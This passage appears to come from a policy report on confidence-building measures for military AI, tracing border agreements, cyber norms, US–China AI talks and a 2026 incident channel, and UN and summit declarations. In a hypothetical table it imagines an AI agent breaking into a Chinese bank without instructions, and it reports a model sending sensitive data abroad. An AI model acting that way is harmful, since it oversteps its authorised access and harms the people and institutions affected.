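China's own record is also evidence against a strict rule that trust must come first. In April 1996 it agreed with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to limit exercises near their borders and to exchange military information about a zone 100 kilometres deep. It made its most detailed border agreements with India, which it had fought in 1962.

### The border between India and China

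India and China have never agreed on where their border runs. In 1993 they accepted a provisional Line of Actual Control and promised to keep their forces near it to a "minimum level". Witherspoon and colleagues describe two further agreements. The first, in 1996, kept combat aircraft and helicopters at least 10 kilometres from the line, set limits on troops and weapons, and banned opening fire within two kilometres of the line. The second, in 2005, gave patrols a procedure to follow when they met on ground both countries claimed.

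Such meetings were common because each army patrolled up to its own version of the line. An exchange of maps might have shown where the versions differed, but it stalled in 2002.

The border was fairly quiet for many years. Nobody had died there from gunfire since 1975, but the first agreement came 18 years later, so the agreements can't be the only reason for the calm.

On 15 June 2020 soldiers fought in the Galwan valley with clubs and stones, and 20 Indians and at least four Chinese died. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said the Indian troops had been carrying firearms but had followed a long-standing practice, under the 1996 and 2005 agreements, of not using them in face-offs. This is unusually direct evidence that a CBM affected how soldiers fought. The soldiers kept the most specific rule, which was also the easiest to observe. The promise to keep forces at a minimum level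 was much vaguer, and India accused China of breaking it by massing troops near the line that spring.

Even the specific rule weakened afterwards. India reportedly allowed its commanders to use firearms in extraordinary circumstances. In September 2020 soldiers fired shots near the line for the first time in decades, and each country blamed the other. The two armies then spent years negotiating how to separate their troops. By September 2022 they had pulled back from several places and created buffer zones where neither patrolled, though soldiers brawled again in another sector that December. In October 2024 the governments announced an arrangement for patrols in the last two disputed areas from the 2020 crisis.

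The history of India and China doesn't fully fit either side of the debate about trust. The two countries made detailed agreements without trusting each other or settling their border, so trust can't be a strict requirement. But 27 years of confidence-building measures didn't create much trust between them either.

A ban on firing within two kilometres of a line would be fairly easy to apply to an armed drone, because its owner could program the limit in and the drone would not break it out of anger. The rest of the Galwan example is harder to apply, because the soldiers there had a way of fighting that was less dangerous than shooting, while a drone armed only with a missile has to fire it or do nothing. Both countries would also have to give their drones the same line, and their patrols had no shared line.

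### Cyberspace

CBMs for cyberspace are a closer parallel to those for AI, since both deal with software that other countries can't see and that private companies often own. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) grew out of the Helsinki conference and includes the United States and Russia but not China. It adopted eleven voluntary measures for cyberspace in December 2013 and five more in 2016. Its members agreed to name contact points, share information about threats and consult each other when an incident might cause tension.

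One measure invites each government to submit a list of the terms it uses, with definitions, because the members had no agreed terminology. Governments also disagree about what security covers. Western governments mostly mean the protection of networks and data, while Russia and China prefer to speak of information security, which can include control over what people read. CNAS says cyber CBMs have achieved little partly because basic definitions are lacking, some countries want to avoid limits on what they do, and the United States, China and Russia lack clearly shared interests.

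A contact point can clear up a misunderstanding, but some cyberattacks are deliberate, including two that Western governments blamed on Russia. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine and damaged companies around the world, and the American and British governments blamed Russia's military. In February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems there and elsewhere in Europe.

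The United Nations took longer than the OSCE and produced less. A group of government experts recommended contact points and other CBMs in 2015, but its successor failed to agree on a report in 2017. The next year the General Assembly set up two parallel bodies, one proposed by the United States and the other by Russia. CNAS warns that countries that dislike one negotiation over a broad code of conduct for military AI could likewise start another. Both UN bodies reached consensus in 2021. A later working group, which finished in July 2025, created a global directory of contact points. The directory opened in May 2024, more than ten years after the OSCE adopted the same idea.

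The best result may have come from a 2015 agreement between the United States and China not to steal commercial secrets through hacking. Ashford, writing in 2021, judged it somewhat successful because Chinese violations had fallen. But American officials had been accusing China of breaking it since 2018.

If military AI follows the same path, governments will find it fairly easy to exchange phone numbers and glossaries and much harder to restrain themselves. One reason to expect better is that rivals' interests overlap more on accidents than on cyberattacks. States gain from hacking each other and would lose that gain by following rules against it, but nobody gains from a drone that fires by mistake. The overlap is smaller for close surveillance and harassment by drones, which governments also do on purpose.

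### How much the Cold War measures achieved

All of this assumes that the Cold War measures worked. A War on the Rocks article proposing new measures for uncrewed systems concedes that successful ones "have been rare". In *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures*, Desjardins argues that enthusiasts have oversold the idea. In her view, CBMs take as much effort and painstaking negotiation as other ways of managing security, can fail as easily, and produce fewer substantial results.

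Historians disagree about how much the European measures mattered. Kosaka, who used British, French and American archives to study the talks that led to the Stockholm agreement, credits the measures with an important role in the mid-1980s (*Overcoming the Second Cold War*). Krepon considers CBMs essential to the improvement in East–West relations but clearly secondary to formal arms control (*Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, 1998). Hughes finds little sign that they gave either side confidence in the other's good intentions, and notes that military exercises remained a source of conflict. Fisher thinks nobody has shown whether CBMs changed how the two sides saw each other, helped along a change that had already begun, or made no difference.

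The disagreement is partly about what the measures were for. Hughes cites a 1983 NATO policy paper that lists, among the alliance's aims for the Stockholm talks, making it difficult for the Soviet bloc to mount an effective attack while complying with the rules. An agreement can do that without increasing trust, and Hughes argues that this focus on security shifted attention from what an opponent intended to what it could do.

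The measures could also do harm. Critics of the Helsinki rules worried that a state might announce an exercise, or even invite observers, to lull its neighbours before an attack. Darilek describes the reverse problem in 1981, when the Soviet Union misused CBMs and held large exercises near Poland to intimidate reformers there. Advance notice can make such a threat clearer. China could likewise comply fully with a notification rule by announcing a deployment of 500 drone boats near Taiwan weeks ahead, and frighten people more than if it had sent the boats quietly.

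In the spring of 1986, researchers at RAND, an American research organization, used two political-military games to test whether CBMs would help leaders make crucial distinctions in a crisis, make no difference or cause trouble (Kahan, Lawrence and colleagues, 1987, *Testing the Effects of Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in a Crisis*). Specialists still considered this an open question 23 years after the hotline was established.

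Ashford correctly observes that the calmest periods of the Cold War were those with détente and CBMs, and the most dangerous were those with military build-ups on both sides. The same pattern would also appear if détente caused both the calm and the CBMs. Klimke, Kreis and Ostermann write in *Trust, but Verify* that the détente of the 1970s created limited trust, which made progress on arms control possible. The dates of the main CBMs fit this explanation. The superpowers agreed to the hotline during a brief thaw in 1963. They signed the accidents agreement, INCSEA and the Helsinki Final Act between 1971 and 1975, when relations were good, and most of the rest between 1986 and 1989, after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power.

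Several of the measures outlasted détente, though, so it can't explain everything. The naval reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when most other contacts had suffered. Improved relations seem to matter more for signing a CBM than for keeping it.

Much of the preparation also took place when relations were poor. In the early 1980s, when the superpowers were barely talking, three American senators proposed new tools for managing crises. Their proposals eventually led to the hotline's fax machines and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. One of the three, John Warner, had negotiated INCSEA.

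## Talks between Washington, Moscow and Beijing

American and Chinese experts began discussing military AI in 2019, but their governments held no official meeting on AI until May 2024. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which sounds much like the hotline in some of the earlier proposals. However, the channel grew mostly out of worry about general-purpose AI models, and neither government has said that it covers weapons. Russia did not take part in any of these talks.

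### Expert talks, 2019–2022

In October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing began the main unofficial, or Track II, dialogue. John Allen, a retired Marine general who then ran Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, described the talks in the magazine Noema in December 2020. The participants discussed which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack and how closely people must supervise the weapons. A list of forbidden targets is harder to check than a rule about distances between ships, because a rival may learn only in wartime whether a military follows the list.

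The dialogue later produced a glossary of AI terms. Imbrie and Kania had asked for common definitions in their December 2019 brief, so the glossary met one of their requests, though only among experts. The dialogue had started two months before the brief, so it can't have been a response to it.

Zhou Bo's February 2020 New York Times article, which asked for rules on AI, is harder to classify. Zhou was a serving senior colonel who worked on military cooperation with other countries, and he probably could not have published it if his superiors had objected. But it was an opinion piece and committed China to nothing. The article cited INCSEA eleven months before Horowitz and Scharre made it their main example, so the naval comparison was not only an American idea. Zhou later retired from the army and joined the Tsinghua centre, so the Chinese side of this discussion also involved few people.

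Writing in *Foreign Policy* in April 2022, Fedasiuk called for ground rules on AI and said the obstacle was that neither the United States nor China trusted the other's intentions. The article appeared four months before Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, so the distrust predated the crisis that ended most military talks. His account is consistent with the Chinese suspicion of American crisis management that Witherspoon and colleagues later reported.

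### Official talks before 2023

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on AI recommended that Washington discuss AI's effect on crisis stability in its existing talks with Russia and set up an equivalent dialogue with China.

The talks with Russia were mainly about nuclear forces. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin relaunched them as the Strategic Stability Dialogue in June 2021, and delegations met in Geneva that July and September. In September they set up two working groups, one on future arms control and one on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects". AI would have fitted the second, but the joint statement did not mention it. A meeting in January 2022 was mostly about Russia's demands over Ukraine and NATO. The United States suspended the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

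Washington had no comparable forum with Beijing. In November 2021 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to look into talks on strategic stability, but the two governments did not hold formal arms control talks for another two years. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled talks between regional commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings on maritime safety.

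Neither breakdown had anything to do with AI, and no proposal about drones could have addressed the causes. The events of 2022 show how easily governments could lose the forums in which officials might have considered the AI proposals. They are not evidence that governments considered the proposals and rejected them.

Russia had little part in the talks after that. In June 2023 Sullivan offered both Russia and China nuclear arms control talks without preconditions, but Russia refused to discuss arms control separately from the war in Ukraine. American and Russian officers agreed to restore high-level military contact in February 2026, but the announcement was about contact in general, not AI specifically. Russia has preferred to discuss AI with China. Xi and Putin agreed in Beijing on May 16, 2024 to consult regularly on AI, two days after Chinese officials had met the Americans in Geneva.

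### Biden, Xi and the Geneva meeting

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023. They did not promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, although the South China Morning Post had reported a few days earlier that they were about to. The American readout said they had affirmed the need to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" through talks between the governments. The Chinese readout listed talks on AI among several areas of cooperation, without describing them as a response to risk. The leaders separately restored the cancelled military talks.

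"Advanced AI systems" was a common term in the debate about large general-purpose models, a debate that had grown quickly since the release of ChatGPT a year earlier. The term could include weapons, but naval officers do not use it for uncrewed boats. Experts had also shifted their attention toward general-purpose models. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that people from American AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice during 2023 to discuss the safety of such models.

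The official meeting took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese side. Neither government named its defence ministry among the participants. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Both called the talks constructive but announced no agreement and no date for another round.

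No second round took place before Biden left office. China suspended the separate arms control talks in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. The one joint result on AI and weapons, the November 2024 pledge on nuclear decisions, came from a meeting between the two presidents.

### The summits of 2026

In early November 2025, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, said he and his Chinese counterpart had agreed to set up military channels to defuse problems. Donald Trump then visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, and China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue on AI. Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with helping bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. The introduction to DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

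The two presidents had agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). To arms control specialists, "strategic stability" means that no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first or race for new weapons. The presidents applied the phrase to their countries' relations as a whole, including trade, so it did not commit them to discussing nuclear forces.

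Reuters reported on July 21 that officials were planning an AI dialogue. According to Asia Times (2026), the risks of the most advanced models and intellectual property protection were due to top the agenda when Xi visited Washington in September. Chinese state media and commentators thought the Americans wanted talks out of fear that China was getting ahead, particularly after it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries that month.

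The American proposal for a channel became public on September 20, after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters as part of trade talks. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press report *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026). China had not yet said whether it accepted, and the proposal left out American controls on chip exports, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Xinhua, 2026), from China's state news agency, called the exchanges candid and constructive. Experts who spoke to Lim and Kok (2026) for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* saw room for cooperation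 on shared weaknesses, such as in cybersecurity, despite American accusations of AI theft.

Xi's state visit ran from September 23 to 25. Just before the two governments published the results, three specialists at the Institute for Security and Technology, which also runs the CATALINK hotline project, observed that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Their article, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), also says that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly.

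### What the two governments wrote

That night the White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published its own list the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI, and the Chinese passage also appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

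| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
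| Status of the channel | "agreed to establish" | "agree to establish" |

The two texts are so similar that the governments clearly negotiated the passage together. That makes the passage firmer than the result of the 2023 meeting, which they described quite differently. The most visible difference is that the Chinese text doesn't use the term "super intelligence". This is the Trump administration's term for all AI, and the White House said that both sides had agreed to use it, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The difference is harmless if both sides mean the same technology, but a foreign official who reads "SI incident" in its ordinary sense might think it excludes a fault in a simple drone.

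Neither passage defines an incident. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that a week after the summit, Bessent said he still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree to it. The governments had apparently agreed to have a channel before agreeing what to send over it. The Soviet and American negotiators of 1963, by contrast, specified details as small as the number of teleprinters.

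AI was seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list. A separate paragraph after the list said that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) reported the memorandum without mentioning AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press report, also treats the memorandum and the AI channel as separate results. It quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level talks and crisis mechanisms as an attempt to make stability between the countries more durable than the presidents' personal relationship.

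### The November reports of a direct alert channel

In November several outlets reported that the two countries were developing a direct alert channel for serious AI incidents (for example, EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). Readers could easily have taken these reports to mean that there was a second agreement, or that the September channel was about to open.

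The source was a speech that Bessent gave in New York on November 10 to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a private group that promotes ties between the two countries. The Treasury released the prepared text. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarizes it. Bessent said that the two sides *expected* to do three things in their dialogue:

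- exchange good practice on evaluating and testing advanced models before release
- keep human judgment in command of the technology
- establish a direct channel so that each country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models

The reports therefore concerned the channel from September, and Bessent was describing a plan. EconoTimes noted that he gave no start date and didn't explain how the two sides would handle an alert. The Chinese report of the same speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), covers the dialogue but not the channel. This omission is weak evidence about China's commitment, since China's own September list includes the channel.

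Bessent added one detail to the September text, that each country would report incidents involving its own models. The channel would therefore share the main weakness of the 1971 accidents agreement, which lets the country that had the accident decide whether to report it.

### Whether it covers weapons, who runs it and whether it works

The term "AI incidents" could cover military systems, and neither September text excludes them. But everything officials have said about the channel's purpose suggests it is meant for civilian models. Bessent told Axios that the talks with He Lifeng had covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups that might use AI for cyber or biological attacks. His November speech was about models and their release, a term militaries do not usually use for weapons. The separate military memorandum also suggests that both governments expect officers to handle military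 incidents over their own lines.

The table applies the public statements to four invented incidents. The judgements are inferences, since neither government has published a list.

| Incident | AI incident channel | Military memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent from an American company breaks into a Chinese bank without instructions to do so | Very likely covered | Not covered |
| A criminal group uses a Chinese open model to plan an attack with a pathogen | Probably covered, if China learns of it | Not covered |
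| An American robot boat fires on a Chinese patrol ship | Unclear | Probably covered, as a crisis between the militaries |
| A Chinese naval drone strays into American-patrolled waters because of a fault in a commercial model it runs on | Unclear | Probably covered, but the officers may not know the cause |

The last case is the most awkward because the officers would have the line, while the company and the civilian regulator would have the technical facts. Unless each government can pass messages quickly between the two groups, the other side could get a prompt call from someone who can't explain what happened.

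The published texts do not name an office on either side to run the channel. The Treasury and the vice premier's office might do so, since Bessent and He negotiated it alongside tariffs, but negotiators often hand arrangements over to others. Karson and Koh had recommended the State Department and China's foreign ministry. A finance ministry would be a fairly sensible choice for handling an uncontrolled AI agent in the banking system, but an odd one for a drone incident.

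On November 10, Bessent spoke of the channel as something still to come. Ten days later he listed the achievements of Trump's Asian trip on television, and Reuters' account of the interview does not mention that the channel had opened. If he had just opened it, he would have had good reason to bring it up, so it probably had not opened by then. It is unclear whether officials held the November round of the dialogue separately from the presidents' meeting.

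### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, 2026, during a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Trump publicly rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi also wanted the two countries to keep the technology under human control.

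Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report republished by AsiaOne. In the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and he later said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

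These are very different promises. If humans had to be involved in *any* military decision, both navies would have to change how they defend their ships, because some shipboard defences can fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. Neither government is likely to have agreed to that in a conversation. The narrower promise would be easy to keep, but it would miss most of the incidents the proposers worried about. A robot boat that fires one burst at a frigate has not launched a major military operation. Any such operation would come afterwards, when the frigate's government decides how to respond, and humans would make that decision anyway.

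The evidence for the understanding also comes from only one official, Bessent, and Reuters' report of the interview mentions no written statement recording it. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Xi's call to keep AI under human control is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm it. The pledge on nuclear decisions is better established because both governments published it.

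The presidents were due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A jointly agreed sentence on military AI, or a memorandum signed by the militaries, would be much more valuable than another interview.

### Where the channel came from

The incident channel resembles some earlier proposals. Horowitz and Scharre had suggested a line for incidents involving autonomous systems, and Ruhl had called for an AI incidents hotline in 2024. Reporters compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The similarities could suggest that Washington had taken the think tanks' advice.

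Most of the evidence suggests that the officials were motivated by concerns other than ships or drones. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that advanced models had made banks more afraid of an outage that would stop them sending money, and that this helped draw Bessent into AI policy. That helps explain why a treasury secretary was negotiating about AI. By September, prominent people in technology and politics were calling for stricter regulation. Bessent said the Chinese had changed their view too, after a Chinese model called Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. This is one negotiator's explanation of the other side's motives, and Chinese commentators had an equally unflattering explanation of his. But he is a good witness to his own concerns, and he did not mention ships or drones.

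China announced the dialogue in May and Reuters reported the plans for it in July, so the public alarm in September can't have caused it, although the alarm may have made an incident channel more urgent. Worry about advanced models was already visible in the American readout of November 2023. The governments' talks on AI seem to have responded to this worry from the beginning, while the proposals from 2019 to 2022 were mainly about weapons.

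The resemblance to a hotline is weak evidence of influence, because the Moscow–Washington line is so famous that an official who had never read a CNAS report could easily have thought of it. Suppose that officials who had absorbed the proposals would suggest an incident channel 90% of the time, and that officials who hadn't would do so 60% of the time. Someone who first put the probability of influence at 25% should then raise it to only 33%. (These numbers are illustrative.)

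If a think tank did shape the channel, Karson and Koh's design is a more likely source than the 2021 report. They published it between the Beijing and Washington summits, and it covers loss of control and misuse by non-state groups, the same two subjects that Bessent mentioned. They and Bessent may just have had the same worries. Their design draws on the record of Cold War hotlines, so the older proposals could have had some indirect influence. People such as Horowitz could also have carried the ideas into government, but he had left the Pentagon before Trump's officials began these talks. Brookings was still hosting discussions in October 2026 on how to make the official dialogue useful, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

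Better evidence would be a briefing paper for Bessent or He that cited the proposals, or a negotiator's account of where the idea came from. Either would come close to settling the question. It would also help to know whether anyone from the Tsinghua dialogue briefed the Chinese delegation. Specific provisions in the military memorandum would be evidence too, because officials are unlikely to arrive at them by chance. A clause that applied the existing rules for encounters to uncrewed craft, or created a signal for a drone that has gone out of control, would closely follow Shugart's 2024 study and the 2021 proposal behind it. If officials influenced by the proposals would include such a clause 30% of the time and others only 2% of the time, finding one should raise the same person's estimate of the probability of influence from 25% to 83%.

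The memorandum could also drop the requirement that callers on the existing military line give 48 hours' notice. That change would help a frigate captain facing an unexplained drone more than anything the two governments have so far agreed about AI.

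## Multilateral forums and declarations

Most countries have no part in the talks between Washington and Beijing, though dozens of them now buy or build military drones. Between 2019 and 2022, the United Nations had no forum that suited the American proposals, though it would seem the obvious place to agree on CBMs for everyone. Governments have since produced several declarations and resolutions on military AI, mostly about how a country should test and supervise its own systems, with little on what it should tell a rival.

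### No home at the UN, 2019–2022

The multilateral forum closest to the subject of military AI confidence-building was a set of talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons. They were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The treaty's members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2017. They argued mainly about whether to ban some or all of these weapons, and how much control a person must keep over an attack.

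That left out much of what worried the people who proposed CBMs. The convention is part of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, whereas Horowitz and Scharre were largely concerned with preventing an incident from starting a conflict. An unarmed drone that strays across a border in peacetime attacks nobody, so a rule about choosing targets doesn't apply to it.

In 2019 the Geneva group adopted eleven guiding principles, one of which called for risk assessments and mitigation when states design, develop, test and deploy such weapons. Puscas pointed out in 2022 that the wording was general and left implementation entirely to each state. She also noted that CBMs for biological weapons and outer space had treaties to build on, while military AI had none.

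The group works by consensus, so an objection from any of the convention's 128 members can stop a decision. Objections tend to come from a few military powers. Those are the countries whose cooperation matters most to a CBM, so outvoting them would not have helped much.

The pandemic then disrupted diplomatic meetings. CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021) records a panel on March 5 of that year at which Kerstin Vignard, who led UNIDIR's support for UN cyber negotiations, described the disruption. In late 2019, states had agreed to hold 25 days of talks on autonomous weapons over the next two years. By the time of the panel, they had held only five, in September 2020, with some delegates in the room and others online. Some governments boycotted those sessions because they would negotiate only in person. The sessions planned for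 November 2020 and the week after the panel did not take place.

Vignard thought that any multilateral forum was unlikely to produce binding rules, with or without a pandemic. She said that frustrated governments might negotiate a ban outside the UN, but that the countries with the most advanced military AI would reject it, and she asked what would apply to them instead.

On a panel reviewing the NSCAI's final report, Helen Toner, then director of strategy at CSET, suggested direct talks between militaries and common testing and evaluation standards. Neither needed a UN mandate, which was a large part of their appeal. Toner called it an open secret that machine-learning systems good enough to recommend films were terrible in settings where mistakes mattered, and wondered why the Pentagon didn't say so more loudly to Moscow and Beijing. Horowitz replied that officials understood the problem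 better than outsiders thought, as shown by what they had not deployed. Scharre said he mostly heard senior leaders pressing to go faster. The panel was not a very independent test of the proposals, because Horowitz and Scharre had both been consultants to the commission, as Scharre disclosed.

At a review conference in December 2021, the convention's members gave the expert group a mandate to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). CBMs could have counted as possible measures, but the group had only ten days of meetings in 2022 to discuss all its topics.

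### China's position paper

China presented a position paper at the same conference on military AI as a whole, a broader subject than the talks covered. Several of its concerns matched those of the American proposers. China warned that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation and escalation, and urged governments to avoid using immature technology that could have serious consequences. It also wanted weapon systems to remain under human control.

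In its paper, China called on major powers in particular not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, a commitment that nobody could verify and that would mostly constrain the country that was ahead. It supported policy dialogue and an international mechanism open to every country. It did not propose a hotline, advance notice of deployments or rules for encounters at sea. Zhou Bo had asked for rules between the two militaries the year before, but his government did not take up that idea in Geneva.

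### UNIDIR's project

UNIDIR ran a project on confidence-building measures (CBMs) for AI. In the project's 2022 framing paper, Puscas divided the technical risks into attacks on a system, weaknesses that a learning system has even when nobody attacks it, and problems in how people and machines work together. The same weakness could misdirect supplies or make an air-defence system fire at something harmless, so a list of software faults isn't enough to decide which ones need a CBM.

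She suggested that states could begin with a narrow measure, for one type of weapon or operation, and add others if the first built trust. She also distinguished CBMs about capabilities, such as publishing test results, from CBMs about behaviour, such as INCSEA, a distinction she took from a 2013 UN report on outer space.

The project produced a catalogue of risks in October 2023 and a second report in 2024. For the second report, Puscas drew up a list of possible CBMs, which a group of states discussed at a closed workshop. The states also answered a survey on how acceptable and how effective the measures would be. By then the project covered AI in international security generally, including civilian uses.

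Governments that disagreed about almost everything else in the Geneva talks said they supported CBMs, but Puscas observed that each described them in a way that suited its existing position:

- The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted that CBMs must not replace a binding instrument. Pakistan argued that they have meaning only alongside binding rules.
- Britain said in 2023 that a binding instrument could not do the work of CBMs. It added that CBMs would not rule out such an instrument, and that states would still need them to put one into practice.
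- Türkiye wanted to give CBMs priority as part of a step-by-step approach.
- Russia referred to their role in collective security without linking them to a treaty.

States had not yet discussed in detail what the measures would be or who would take part. Undefined ideas are easy to agree on, so this broad support is weak evidence that states would have agreed to a specific measure such as 42 days' notice of drone deployments.

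### The Political Declaration of 2023

The United States instead wrote its own text and invited other states to join. It presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including most American allies but not China or Russia.

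The declaration isn't legally binding. Governments that endorse it commit to "appropriate and rigorous testing" of military AI throughout its life, to training the people who use it, and to safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Senior officials are to oversee the most consequential uses. The governments also promise to "release appropriate information" about how they carry out these commitments and to keep meeting.

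These provisions cover part of what Horowitz and Scharre proposed on testing and evaluation. Leaders say publicly that testing matters, and governments publish some information about their procedures. The declaration omits almost everything else Horowitz and Scharre proposed, including notice of deployments, marking, rules for encounters and a hotline for reporting accidents. The February version included human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version did not.

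Horowitz was working at the Pentagon by then and publicly supported the declaration, so his earlier proposals are more likely to have influenced it than to have influenced the later US–China incident channel. The declaration is limited as a CBM, though, because Norway did not fear an American drone attack, and a promise between the two countries does little to reassure Chinese commanders. China can read whatever the supporters publish, but each supporter decides how much information is "appropriate".

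### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, called REAIM, for governments, companies and academics. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, both the United States and China endorsed a call to action. It warned that adopting AI too slowly could put a military at a disadvantage, while adopting it before sufficient testing could cause inadvertent harm. The same two fears drive the race to the bottom on safety that the proposers described. The call encouraged exchanging more lessons about reducing risk but set out no procedure for doing so.

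The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed Blueprint for Action. It supported CBMs in general terms and repeated the Western pledge on nuclear decisions. More than 60 countries signed, including the United States, but China did not, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

The third summit was due in September 2025 but took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Its text, Pathways to Action, was meant to put the earlier principles into practice. Supporters agreed to test their systems, assess risks and share information on how they oversee military AI where national security allowed. CIGI reports that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it; the United States and China did not.

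Support fell as the texts became more practical, although the American withdrawal also followed a change of president. The Dutch defence minister said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries went ahead. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements* (2026) similarly blames the worry that sharing would benefit an opponent. This worry is reasonable for test methods, as Imbrie and Kania recognized, but it makes less sense for a phone number or a rule about keeping 500 metres from a frigate. The summits have largely ignored these less sensitive measures and concentrated on the ones that raise the concern.

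heise online's *Artificial Intelligence* reports hopes for a shared database of incidents involving military AI, a modest idea that might avoid this problem. It would be similar to the accident reports discussed earlier, but governments could submit cases months later, once the cases were less embarrassing and the engineers knew the cause. The database would help other militaries avoid the same fault, but it would not help a captain in the middle of an incident.

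### The General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no single country can block a resolution. The Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024, on a proposal from the Netherlands and South Korea. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. Only Russia and North Korea voted against the resolution.

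A second resolution, in December 2025, set up a three-day informal exchange in Geneva. Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that states and non-governmental organizations met there from June 15 to 17, started from the Secretary-General's report of the previous year, and considered what the Assembly might do next. The United States did not attend.

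An exchange of views is a CBM in a weak sense, because governments learn how others think about the risks. But the resolutions do not oblige anyone to report a deployment or answer a question about an accident. Their main advantage is that they cover AI used to recommend targets or advise commanders, which the talks on autonomous weapons mostly leave out. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, warned that states might be missing a chance to connect the two discussions.

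The Assembly has also passed yearly resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023. Russia has opposed them from the start. The United States voted for the first ones but joined Russia in opposing the 2025 text, while China abstained.

### The Geneva text of September 2026

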